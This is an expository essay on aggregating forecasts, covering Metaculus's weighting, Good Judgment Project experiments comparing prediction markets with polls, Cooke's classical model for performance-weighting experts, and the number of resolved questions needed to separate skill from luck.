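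Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal again forecast 80%, 50% and 20%, and their track records give them reputation scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Raising these scores to the fourth power gives Cal 79% of the weight, Ben 19% and Ann 2%. The weighted average is 27%, and extremizing with a = 1.5 lowers it to 18%. If the recency rule drops Cal's forecast because it is old, the same formula gives 54%, so the recency rule can affect the result as much as the track records do.

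### The Metaculus Prediction and the median that outlived it

The Metaculus Prediction worked in broadly the same way. Each time a question resolved, users' reputations rose or fell according to how many points they had earned on it relative to everyone else. A proprietary model corrected for each user's calibration, gave more weight to users with better reputations, and extremized the result.

Metaculus's main published figure today, the Community Prediction, doesn't use track records. It takes each person's latest forecast, numbers them from oldest to newest, and gives forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n. The result is the weighted median, the value with half the total weight on either side, so a few extreme forecasts barely move it. With 100 forecasters, the newest dozen forecasts get about half the weight. Metaculus leaves bots out by default and withdraws any forecast that hasn't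 been renewed for 10% of the question's lifetime. That is 18 years for the question on weakly general AI, which runs from 2020 to 2200.

In the Metaculus dates for AGI that newspapers quote, a newcomer's forecast therefore has the same weight as an equally recent one from someone with ten years of good scores.

How much accuracy did the weighting add? The gap was small on every measure.

| Measure | Metaculus Prediction | Community Prediction |
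|---|---|---|
| Brier score, questions resolved in 2021 (lower is better) | 0.107 | 0.108 |
| Brier score, over the whole life of questions (lower is better) | 0.122 | 0.127 |
| Log score, yes-or-no questions, at resolution (higher is better) | 0.438 | 0.426 |
| Log score, yes-or-no questions, over their whole life (higher is better) | 0.280 | 0.261 |

The first row comes from Metaculus's FAQ and the second from *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, which adds that the gap can be larger in some categories, including AI. The log scores, from 2022, show a gap in the same direction as the Brier scores.

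Metaculus describes the weighted forecast as "deprecated since November 2024" and now shows it only in a tool called the Aggregation Explorer. Its FAQ gives no reason. The date fits a complete rewrite of the site, which Metaculus announced in its *Predictions as Public Works Project*, saying it had cut or simplified "some less-used features" without listing them. *Updates to Metaculus API*, a notice to programmers from shortly before the launch, still had both forecasts in the data feed. Most likely, a gain of a few thousandths didn't justify maintaining a second model, but that is a guess.

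Metaculus still uses track records to pick the Pro Forecasters it pays to work on client projects. Candidates need at least 75 resolved questions, a year of experience and high rankings on several leaderboards. This is also a weighting scheme, since it gives the people it hires a weight of one and everyone else a weight of zero.

### Markets against polls, with forecasters assigned at random

If a poll on one website is more accurate than a market on another, the difference could come from the method or from the people using it. The Good Judgment Project could separate the two effects because it had thousands of volunteers and could assign them to either method. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) describes the first large experiment of this kind. Over two seasons of the tournament, more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events. Some traded in a prediction market, while others submitted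 probabilities, alone or in teams of up to 15. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the researchers left superforecasters out of this comparison.

In both seasons the market price was more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. The team polls beat the market only after the researchers discounted old forecasts, weighted people by past performance and recalibrated the result. The polls had their biggest advantage at the start of long questions, and the two methods were about equally accurate in the last few weeks before resolution.

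The experiment by Dana and colleagues is cleaner still, because the same people supplied both the market price and the pooled forecast. The researchers randomly assigned 535 volunteers to a market with 113 yes-or-no questions, which stayed open for 102 days on average. Each trader had to state the probability of the event before placing an order. This let the researchers compare the market price with a pool of the traders' stated beliefs, built up one step of the recipe at a time.

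| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Stated beliefs, plain average | 0.283 |
| Only the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| With track-record weights as well | 0.217 |
| With extremizing as well | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |

These scores are on Brier's original scale, where a 50% forecast scores 0.5. Discounting old forecasts and weighting by track record contributed about equally, while extremizing added little. The finished pool scored 7% better than the market price, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The traders had also seen the price before they stated a belief, so the pool had access to the market's information. This is stronger evidence for asking traders what they think than for replacing the market with a poll.

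Track-record weights and extremizing together cut the error in the table by 16%, from 0.249 to 0.210, while similar additions at Metaculus cut error by between 1% and 4%. One possible reason is that Metaculus users choose their own questions and the keenest update most often, so a pool that favours recent forecasts already favours them.

Market design matters too. Traders in these two studies dealt with one another through a list of offers, as they do on Kalshi and Polymarket. If nobody has posted an offer near the right price, a trader with good information can't do much with it. The economist Robin Hanson designed an alternative, the logarithmic market scoring rule, in which a program always stands ready to trade. For a contract that pays $1, its price for YES is

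$$\frac{e^{q_{yes}/b}}{e^{q_{yes}/b} + e^{q_{no}/b}}$$

where the q's are the numbers of contracts traded on each side and b sets how slowly the price moves. The Good Judgment Project used b = 250, so buying 100 YES contracts in a new market moved the price from 50 to 60 cents. Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to one design or the other and compared them on 147 questions. The automated version scored 0.211 and the ordinary one 0.245. Most of the difference came from questions with few traders and from the early part of each question's life.

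In the final season the project ran the automated market against team polls, each with an ordinary crowd and with superforecasters. The Brier scores on 136 questions, again on the doubled scale, were:

| | Ordinary crowd | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team polls, full recipe | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

The polls were slightly ahead in both columns, by an average of 0.015, which could easily be chance. Much of their lead among superforecasters came from extremizing. Applying the same a = 1.32 to the superforecasters' market prices improved the score from 0.173 to 0.161, though extremizing prices didn't help in the study by Dana and colleagues. The factor 1.32 happens to match the average slope that Le found for real-money contracts more than a month from resolution.

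Every trader in these markets started with the same $10,000 in play money. As the Kelly result shows, a trader's wealth is then itself a kind of track record. Atanasov told Penn Today that the market "has its own way of identifying skill", through earnings, and that the poll's algorithm did the same job. So the experiments mostly compare two ways of measuring track record, and they don't test what happens when traders bring in outside money, as they do on Polymarket.

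Comparisons with real-money markets are scarcer and less clean. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* compares superforecasters' predictions with Polymarket's prices on interest-rate decisions by four central banks. The superforecasters scored 0.135 against Polymarket's 0.159 (lower is better), and they did better on 76% of days. Good Judgment sells these predictions, so it has an interest in the result. The 1,756 daily forecasts also cover far fewer meetings, and forecasts for the same meeting on successive days are nearly identical. Astral Codex Ten's *Try The 2025 ACX/Metaculus Forecasting Contest* mentions a plan for a fair contest between Metaculus and Polymarket, which its author expected Metaculus to win, but nobody arranged it.

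### A few superforecasters or a large crowd?

In the final-season table, changing the people affected the score three times as much as changing the method. Using superforecasters improved the score by about 0.045 in either system, even though the ordinary crowds were more than three times larger. A plain average of the superforecasters' polls, with no weights or extremizing, scored 0.166, better than the full method applied to the ordinary crowd. When Atanasov and colleagues cut the superforecasters to two teams, or 24 to 28 people, the average score was still 0.176.

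The superforecasters were better than the ordinary crowd at discrimination, meaning they gave clearly higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. They were no better calibrated than the crowd.

Some of the superforecasters' advantage might come from how the project treated them, since it put them in teams with one another and invited them to workshops. But the superforecasters in the market traded alone and still did much better than the ordinary traders, so teamwork can't be the whole explanation. The comparison between elite polls and elite markets is weaker than the one between ordinary crowds, because the project didn't assign superforecasters at random. Of the 107 who returned from the previous season's elite polls, 85 chose to stay in them.

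The Metaculus data point the other way. On 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters, the median forecast of the 5 to 30 people with the best reputations was almost always less accurate than the median of everyone. The top five did worse than the remaining users combined. Groups of 20 or more beat the remaining users only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters. Removing the people with the worst reputations made the crowd slightly less accurate.

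These findings can be reconciled. Metaculus's best users were volunteers who forecast when they felt like it, so on a long question many of their forecasts had gone stale, while a crowd of 200 always had someone reacting to the news. Their reputation scores also mixed accuracy with participation, and some people would have reached the top group by luck. The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters had time, colleagues and a title to live up to. A small group therefore seems to beat a crowd if somebody organizes it and keeps it working on the question, and pooling the latest forecasts of people picked from a leaderboard isn't enough.

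A pool can also weight people by what they add to the crowd. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* proposes measuring each person's contribution relative to the group and giving weight only to people whose contribution is positive. With 1,233 forecasters and almost 200 events, this beat an unweighted average. An ordinary track record would rate someone who copies the crowd as highly as the crowd itself, even though removing that person would lose nothing.

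### Weighting the person or weighting the bet

Weighting by track record gives a person the same weight on every question, whereas a trader can stake a lot on one question and nothing on the next. Suppose Ann and Cal have equal wealth and equally good records. On each of two questions, Ann says 80% and Cal says 20%, but Ann knows the first subject well and Cal knows the second. A reputation-weighted pool gives 50% both times.

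In a market, each can bet more on the subject they know, so nobody else has to know in advance who the expert is on which subject. Suppose each bets the full Kelly amount on the subject they know and a fifth of it on the other. Ann's weight on the first question is then five times Cal's, and the first price is (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2)/1.2 = 70 cents. The second price is 30 cents.

A probability alone doesn't show how much the forecaster knows about the question. Someone who has studied a question for a week and found both outcomes equally likely reports 50%, and so may someone who has never thought about it. If the market price is 80 cents, the first person will sell and the second should stay out. A pool can partly distinguish them by letting people skip questions or by keeping a separate record for each subject, but then each record is based on fewer results.

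However, bet size is a useful signal only to the extent that traders know their own limits. Overconfident traders bet heavily too, as the large trades on Kalshi's political contracts suggest. Large bets also make it harder to judge a trader's skill from their record. Atanasov and colleagues found that the correlation between people's rankings in one season and the next was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets. The correlation was probably lower in markets because one big bet can decide a trader's balance for the whole season, while a Brier score limits the damage from any single question.

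When the project moved the top 2% of its market traders into superforecaster polls, they scored about as well as forecasters who had qualified through polls. High earners in a play-money market were evidently good at estimating probabilities, not only at trading.

### What points and prizes reward

Ranking forecasters against each other can reward exaggeration even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose 50 people who all know that an event has a 60% chance compete for one prize on that question. If 49 report 60%, the last can also report 60% and split the prize 50 ways, or report 99% and have a 60% chance of winning it outright. Reporting 99% has a worse expected Brier score, 0.39 against 0.24. But if the event happens, the person who exaggerated wins the prize and has the best record, so the pool will give them more weight next time.

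Asking more questions weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Traders in the Good Judgment Project had the same temptation as people in the polls, because their leaderboard ranked them by total balance and the top 2% became superforecasters.

Metaculus's Baseline Accuracy leaderboard ranks forecasters by the sum of their scores across questions, which rewards volume. Ten quick forecasts worth 30 points each beat one careful forecast worth 70. Metaculus presents it as a virtue that people rank higher the more accurate predictions they share, which is reasonable for a platform that wants many questions answered. But a serious forecast on whether advanced AI will escape human control might take days of reading, and the same hours spent on football and elections would earn far more points. Metaculus's Peer scores, which compare people with others on the same question, remove the advantage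 of choosing easy questions, but they don't reward the days of reading.

Copying is a subtler problem. The Community Prediction is often better than any individual, as Metaculus says, so a user who repeats it will earn a respectable Brier record without knowing anything. A reputation-weighted pool may then give the copier extra weight, which makes the crowd's existing opinion look better supported than it is. To limit this, Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question first opens. A market deals with copying more simply, because someone who believes the probability the price implies has no reason to trade and can't profit on average by trading at a fair price.

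Contests also discourage people from sharing what they know, because their rivals could use it. The Good Judgment Project addressed this by scoring each team by the median of its members' scores, so forecasters benefited from explaining good arguments to their teammates. Markets give traders a reason to keep quiet until they have bought, but their purchases move the price, which reveals part of what they know.

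### When each has the edge

Polls suit questions that few people would trade on or that are far from resolution. They let an organization keep wealth out of the weights, choose who takes part, and ask participants to explain their forecasts. When a trained formula combined the forecasts, polls did at least as well as the markets in the Good Judgment Project's experiments.

The pools' results depended on training. The project fitted its final-season settings to data from three earlier seasons with 346 resolved questions, most of which had lasted a few months. Without track records to draw on, its pools did worse than the market in both experiments. One of these pools only discounted old forecasts, and it is the closest of them to what Metaculus publishes now.

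A market doesn't require anyone to choose an exponent or decide which past questions resemble the new one, and it lets people with relevant knowledge but no track record take part. These are advantages for new kinds of questions about AI. But the markets in these experiments paid out regularly, so their success doesn't show how a market would do on questions that never pay out.

Anyone who can get both kinds of forecast should probably average them. Dana and colleagues found that the simple mean of the market price and the traders' pooled beliefs was more accurate than the price alone on 85% of the 113 questions, so the price must not have reflected everything the traders knew.

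## How does Cooke's method weight experts, and does it hold up?

Cooke's method typically needs about ten seed questions per study, far fewer resolved questions than the Good Judgment Project's pool needed. Cooke developed it at Delft University of Technology, and much of its early use was in nuclear safety, where nobody can measure the quantities that matter most. It is formally called the classical model, after the classical statistical tests it uses to score experts.

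A panel usually has between 4 and 21 experts. They answer both the seed questions and the target questions, which are the reason for the study. In *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) wanted to know how steel moves through the US economy. Their example of a seed question is the share of American pig iron consumed in Indiana over a given period.

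For each question, an expert gives three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. A 5% quantile of 200 means that the expert sees a 5% chance that the answer is 200 or less. The expert is 90% sure that the answer lies between the 5% and 95% quantiles. Experts often protest that they don't know the answer. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, advise the analyst to reply that nobody does, and that a very uncertain expert should give a very wide range.

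### Scoring an expert on the seeds

The three quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins. If an expert is calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins and 5% in the highest. Call these expected shares p, and call the shares that the analyst observes over N seeds s. The gap between them is the relative information

$$I(s,p) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

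which is zero when the shares match. If the expert is calibrated and the seeds are independent, 2N times this number roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve in statistics. The expert's statistical accuracy is the chance that a draw from this curve is at least as large as the observed value:

$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\, I(s,p)\right)$$

An expert's calibration score in Cooke's method is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly on the seed questions through bad luck.

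| | Lowest bin (5%) | Second bin (45%) | Third bin (45%) | Highest bin (5%) | 2N × I | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated expert, on average | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Ann | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

Ben was 90% sure of every range, but only four of the ten contained the answer. Ann missed twice, when a calibrated expert would miss about once, and still got the highest score possible with ten seeds. So ten seeds are enough to show that Ben is overconfident, but too few to distinguish ranges that contain the answer 90% of the time from ranges that contain it 80% of the time.

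Cooke's method also assumes that the seed questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that related seeds make calibrated experts look less calibrated than they are, because one surprise can throw off several answers at once.

### From scores to weights

Someone could stay calibrated by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke's method also rewards narrow ones. For each question the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, if known, and widens it by 10% on each side. The information score compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over that interval. If bin k takes up a share r_k of the interval's width, the score for one question is

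$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

and the analyst averages it over the seeds.

Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 100. Ann puts her three quantiles at 25, 50 and 75, for a score of 0.37. Ben puts his at 47.5, 50 and 52.5, for a score of 2.38. The true answer affects this score only by helping to set the interval, so anyone can get a high information score by choosing three numbers close together.

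An expert's weight is proportional to statistical accuracy times information, and it is zero if statistical accuracy is below a cut-off α:

$$w \propto C \times \text{information} \quad \text{if } C \ge \alpha, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

If Ann and Ben gave similar ranges on every seed, Ann's product is 0.83 × 0.37 = 0.30 and Ben's is 0.0018 × 2.38 = 0.004. Ben would get 1.4% of the weight, or none with any cut-off between 0.002 and 0.83.

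The analyst chooses the cut-off by trying the possible values in turn. Each value leaves a different set of experts, whose distributions the analyst combines in a linear pool. The pool gives a distribution for every seed question, so the analyst can score it like an expert. The analyst picks the cut-off whose pool has the highest product of statistical accuracy and information, and applies the resulting weights to the target questions.

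The cut-off can only drop experts from the bottom of the ranking, and sometimes a different selection would score better. Cooke and Goossens describe a study of real-estate risk with three portfolio managers and two risk analysts, in which the method gave all the weight to one manager. Adding the third-ranked expert would have raised the pool's score, but the rule doesn't allow skipping the second-ranked expert, who would have lowered it. Cooke and Goossens accept that loss because, if the analyst could pick whichever combination scored best, an expert's influence would stop reflecting their performance, and experts would have a reason to tilt their answers.

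The weights come in two versions. Global weights use an expert's average information score, so the expert counts the same on every question. Item weights use the score for each question separately, so an expert who gives a wide range on one question counts for less on it. Item weights therefore work like bet sizes in a market, and they share the weakness of relying on people to know the limits of their own knowledge. In *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (2016), Cooke mentions anecdotal evidence that experts get better at this with training.

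### Why overconfidence costs so much

Ben's ranges were a tenth as wide as Ann's, which raised his information score about sixfold but cut his statistical accuracy by a factor of about 460. To match Ann's weight, he would need an information score of about 170. The highest score Cooke and Goossens list for the best expert in any of their 45 studies is 4.3. Cooke chose the two measures partly because statistical accuracy changes much faster than information, so that information would only separate experts who are about equally well calibrated.

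The imbalance makes sense because experts face no immediate penalty for giving narrow ranges, which are what clients most want to hear. Overconfidence is also the norm. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that about three-quarters of 530 experts in 49 studies had a statistical accuracy below 0.05. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* (Colson and Cooke) similarly counts fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies as statistically accurate.

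The cut-off is also meant to encourage experts to report their true beliefs. Cooke proved that with a cut-off, as the number of seed questions grows, experts get the highest expected weight only if their stated probabilities match their beliefs. This guarantee is weaker than the Brier score's, which holds for a single question, and ten seed questions are far fewer than the large number Cooke's proof assumes. Calleo also notes that critics have objected that the calibration score isn't a proper scoring rule.

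Cooke argues against adding up Brier scores over the seeds instead, because the total can miss miscalibration entirely. A forecaster who gives every toss of an unknown coin a 50% chance of heads gets the same total after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails. This is a good objection when judging one forecaster alone, but it is weaker when several people forecast the same tosses. Anyone who noticed the run of heads would get a better total, and relative scores like Metaculus's would show the difference.

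### What the Delft studies found

By 2006 Cooke's group and others had run 45 panels for paying clients. Cooke and Goossens published the results as the TU Delft database, which covers 521 experts and over 67,000 probability distributions on subjects including volcanoes, dams, and option trading. For each study, they compared the pool with performance weights, the pool with equal weights, and the single best expert.

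The performance-weighted pool scored higher than both the equal-weight pool and the best expert in 27 studies, measured by the product of statistical accuracy and information. In another 15, the best expert received all the weight, so the pool was identical to that expert. Equal weights came first once, in a study of ammonia, and the best expert came first twice. In one of those two, a study of how radioactive material moves through soil, all four experts and both pools scored very poorly. Cooke and Goossens attributed this to a small panel and bad luck.

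The later studies are more uniform and better documented. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) report that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 run between 2006 and 2015. The performance-weighted pool's combined score was typically 3.4 times the equal-weighted pool's with global weights and 3.9 times with item weights.

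These results are weaker than they sound, because the analyst chose the cut-off to maximize the pool's score on the seeds and then compared the pools by the same score on the same seeds. Colson and Cooke reply that success wasn't guaranteed, and they are right that without the optimized cut-off, equal weights had better statistical accuracy in 30% of the studies. But that mostly shows how much the optimization contributes. The performance-weighted pool needs to do well on questions that weren't used to set its weights.

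### Testing the weights on fresh questions

Target questions would make the best test, but analysts rarely learn the answers. The real-estate study was an exception, since the rents it was meant to predict became known a year later. Over the seed questions and the new rents together, the performance-weighted pool had a statistical accuracy of 0.82 and the equal-weight pool 0.005. On the original seeds, though, the equal-weight pool's medians were slightly closer to the truth. So which pool is better can depend on whether the client wants a best guess or a trustworthy range.

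In other studies, researchers have to split the seed questions, using some to set the weights and the rest to test them. Robert Clemen did this first, in 2008. He removed one seed question at a time, recomputed the weights without it, and scored the pool on the removed question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng extended the test and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they later tested 40.

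Cooke objects that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weights, and gives an example with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails they have done equally well, so a pool that weights them by likelihood, the probability each gave to the observed tosses, gives heads a 50% chance. If one tail is removed, the first expert's likelihood is four times the second's, so the pool gives heads 68% and the removed tail only 32%. If a head is removed instead, the pool gives that head only 32%. When each of the ten tosses is removed in turn, the combined likelihood of the removed results is about a hundredth of what it was under the original pool.

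The bias is real, because removing a result shifts the weights away from it. But part of the penalty would remain in a fair test. When the pool that learned from those nine tosses forecasts a new toss of a fair coin, its average logarithmic score is 0.76, worse than the 0.69 of an equal-weight pool that forecasts 50%. The example also shows how far a single observation can move the weights. In real studies, dropping one seed question can change an expert's statistical accuracy by a factor of three.

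Cooke also disputes some of the critics' calculations. Lin and Cheng's figures differ widely from the published ones for the same studies, and Cooke reports that a program by Flandoli and colleagues optimized the cut-off incorrectly. But fixing this didn't help the performance weights. In a study of Vesuvius, they were ahead by 0.377 to 0.365 with the faulty program, but behind by 0.231 to 0.380 with a program that matches the standard software. In the other study that Cooke checked, they stayed ahead by less.

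The checked program came from Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani. In 2014 they tried every possible way of splitting the seeds in 62 studies, which for 15 seeds means 32,766 splits, and found that performance weights did significantly better than equal weights. The median of the performance-weighted pool was also closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million test predictions, which partly answers the complaint that the method wins only on its own measure. The predictions overlap heavily, so the real sample is the 62 studies.

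Splits that set the weights from one or two seeds are not very informative, since no analyst would weight experts from so few. Colson and Cooke therefore proposed using 80% of the seeds to set the weights and the rest to test them. With ten seeds there are 45 such splits, each with two test questions.

| Test | How the researchers split the seeds | Studies | Performance weights ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
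| Clemen | Remove one at a time | 14 | 9 |
| Colson and Cooke | 80% to set weights, 20% to test | 33 | 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 80% to set weights, 20% to test | 49 | 42 |

If the two kinds of weight were equally good, 42 or more wins out of 49 would happen about twice in ten million tries.

The win comes entirely from narrower ranges. On fresh seeds the performance-weighted pools had an average statistical accuracy of 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. Their information scores were about twice as high, which Cooke and colleagues say corresponds roughly to a 90% range half as wide. They call the loss in accuracy modest. For a study with two test seeds, though, 0.43 is about what an expert would average if their 90% ranges contained the answer three times in four, and 0.54 corresponds to nearly nine times in ten. (This assumes that misses are as likely on one side as the other.)

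Such small tests also favour narrow ranges. On two seeds, a calibrated expert averages a statistical accuracy of 0.56, and an expert who misses as often as Ben averages 0.20. That gap is small enough for Ben's narrow ranges to win on the combined score, though with ten seeds Ben's combined score would be close to zero. A small test set shrinks differences in statistical accuracy but not differences in information, so its weakness does not apply quite equally to both pools, though Colson and Cooke argue that it does.

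Still, performance weights had the higher average combined score across the studies at every split size tested, including those with larger test sets. The advantage is probably real, but it is smaller than the win counts suggest. Whether it is worth having depends on how much the client would lose from a range that is too narrow, which could be a lot for a forecast of AI catastrophe.

### Are some experts really better than others?

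Equal weighting is easiest to defend if differences between experts' scores are noise, for example because someone was tired or unlucky with the choice of seed questions. Cooke and colleagues call this the random expert hypothesis. They tested it by randomly reassigning the panel's answers to each seed question among its experts, so that a shuffled "expert" might have Ann's answer to one question and Ben's to the next. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies.

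If Ben's overconfidence is a habit, most of his ten answers will show it. Shuffling spreads those answers around the panel, so no shuffled expert is likely to score as badly as Ben did. If Ben was just unlucky, shuffling should make no difference on average.

In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. Cooke and colleagues estimate that experts' scores might differ only by luck in about a fifth of the studies. The shuffled panels reproduced the very high scores better than the very low ones, so seed questions seem to be better at identifying bad experts than the best ones.

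*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) describes using Cooke's method to weight the answers of several language models by their performance on seed questions. Cooke's weights gave the best balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though they were not the best on every measure. Their advantage was clearer when the group included unreliable models.

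Cooke and colleagues go further and conclude that rejecting the random expert hypothesis also rejects the idea that equal weights are at least as good as performance weights, but that doesn't follow. Experts can differ in skill even when ten seed questions are too few to measure the differences precisely enough for the weights to help. The shuffling test shows that experts differ on the seed questions, but because it uses only those questions, it can't show that an expert's habits carry over to the target questions.

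### When one expert gets all the weight

In a third of the original Delft studies, one expert received all the weight. Clients who paid for a panel tend to find this strange. Cooke and Goossens usually reply that a weight of zero doesn't mean an expert was useless, because the other experts had already supplied what that person knew, and having the extra experts makes it possible to test how much the answer would change if someone had been missing.

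The results give this some support. In the 49 later studies, the performance-weighted pool typically scored twice as high as the equal-weighted pool on fresh seed questions when one expert had all the weight, and 1.4 times as high otherwise. The quality of the best expert mattered most. If that person's statistical accuracy was below 0.5, the ratio fell to 1.2.

But the choice of that expert can depend heavily on which seeds are used. A 2018 study of how melting ice sheets will raise the sea level had 20 experts and 16 seeds. Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights using each of the 560 possible groups of 13 seeds. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the share ranged from none of the weight to all of it. Cooke and colleagues conclude that this kind of test supports the method in general but not the particular weights from any one study.

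Luck alone can produce very unequal weights. A perfectly calibrated expert's statistical accuracy score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If two such experts give equally narrow ranges, one will get more than ten times the other's weight about one time in ten.

The reply about spare experts also assumes that the dropped experts hold views similar to those that remain, which is often false on AI. Suppose one panellist expects a tenfold rise in some measure of AI capability within two years and everyone else expects a doubling. If that panellist does badly enough on the seeds to be dropped, the pool loses the possibility of a tenfold rise, whereas an equal-weight pool would give it a small probability. Cooke and Goossens themselves see no scientific objection to equal weights as long as the resulting pool is acceptably calibrated.

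Combining experts' whole distributions in a linear pool, with either equal or performance weights, is more accurate than averaging their best guesses. Cooke and colleagues give the example of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, while the medians of both pools were close to 200. Across 570 predictions, averaging the medians gave errors typically 1.65 times those of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times those of the equal-weight pool. Performance weights therefore cut the typical error by about 12% compared with equal weights, but this may overstate their benefit because the errors were measured on the same seed questions used to set the weights.

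### Choosing the seeds

Seed questions work only if they require the same knowledge and judgement of uncertainty as the target questions. General-knowledge questions aren't suitable. Cooke and Goossens cite studies in which experts' performance on them didn't predict performance in the experts' own fields.

Seed questions can test expertise poorly even when they come from the right field. In a study of space debris, the seeds were the numbers of tracked particles that entered orbit each year from 1961 to 1986, and the target was the amount of debris over the next ten years. The experts did not know the yearly figures and assumed that the number rose steadily, when it actually varied erratically, so their scores reflected little of what they did know.

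The format of a seed question can affect how much weight an expert gets. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, asked three specialists ten seed questions about motor neurone disease. Six asked for percentages and four for a number of patients per 100,000. One expert gave very different answers from the others on those four, and the method gave that expert zero weight and the other two 52% and 48%. Without those four questions, the same expert would have had the largest weight, 45%.

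Cooke says that critics raise the problem of unrepresentative seeds in virtually every study. In *Building on Foundations* (2021), an interview, he responds by asking whether you would give two experts equal weight on the target if one was accurate and informative on the seeds and the other was wildly overconfident. Most people wouldn't, and the argument is persuasive when the experts differ that much. It is much less persuasive when their scores are 0.6 and 0.2, or when the target is far from anything the seeds cover, which is the difficulty with seeds for advanced AI.

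The format of seed questions is also a problem for AI. All the Delft studies asked about quantities, such as a deposition rate or a rent, which suits questions like how much computing power the largest training run will use. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether an AI system will escape human control, the method sorts events into probability bins of 10%, 20% and so on, and needs enough events in the bins to check the probabilities. This version of the method has no comparable body of studies behind it.

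### Letting the experts talk

Cooke's method combines experts' judgements by formula, and its basic form doesn't require them to agree on anything. Two other protocols use more discussion.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") was designed for yes-or-no events as well as quantities. Each expert makes a private estimate, sees the others' estimates, discusses the differences, and then makes a second private estimate. The analyst combines the second estimates by formula, and can use performance weights. *Building on Foundations* calls it a promising combination of Cooke's method with feedback rounds. The discussion can catch a misread question before it lowers an expert's weight, and because the final estimates are private, nobody has to give in to the most forceful participant.

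In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts first give their own ranges, then meet with a facilitator to compare them and agree on one distribution for the group. If they can't agree, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. SHELF uses no seed questions or weights, so an expert's influence depends on their arguments and, inevitably, their personality.

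Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with Cooke's method and equal weights on their ten seeds. To keep the test fair, they calculated Cooke's weights for each seed from the other nine.

| Forecast | Error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Cooke's method | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
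| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

SHELF came first on two of the three measures and Cooke's method on the third. The group meeting helped with the troublesome questions, since the expert who had made errors on the per-100,000 scale moved closer to the others after they talked. But SHELF had an easier task, because the experts were answering each question for the second time. The study had only three experts. The formulas that Williams and colleagues print for Cooke's weights also differ slightly from Cooke's own.

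The group's ranges were also narrower than those from either formula. That helped here, but people who have just persuaded one another can become more confident without learning anything new. Cooke's main complaint about SHELF is that its users don't check their results against outcomes, so nobody knows how often this happens. Williams's study shows that seed questions make such checks possible, and a group that had agreed on a distribution for a question about AI could answer a few seed questions in the same meeting.

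## How many resolved questions does it take to tell skill from luck?

Ten seed questions can expose an expert as overconfident as Ben, but separating two good forecasters takes hundreds. Suppose Ann's true Brier advantage over Cal is 0.02, meaning that Ann would score 0.02 better per question in the very long run. On any single question the gap between their scores depends mostly on what happens, and its standard deviation might be 0.15. An analyst who wants an 80% chance of detecting Ann's advantage, using a test that gives false alarms 5% of the time, needs

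$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.15}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 440$$

independent questions. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%.

MacKay (2025) explains in *Who has the best probabilities?* why luck is such a large part of the score. If two forecasts of an event differ by d, the outcome can change the gap between their Brier scores by 2d, so the gap has a standard deviation of up to d. But a forecaster who is off by d scores, on average, only d² worse per question than one who knows the true probability. Halving the error therefore halves the noise but quarters the better forecaster's average advantage, so it takes four times as many questions to tell the two apart.

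| Typical error of the weaker forecaster | Average loss per question to a perfect one | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.04 | about 200 |
| 14 points | 0.02 | about 400 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | about 800 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | about 3,100 |

These figures are for events with a true chance near 50%. Outcomes of lopsided events are less noisy, so fewer questions give the same error.

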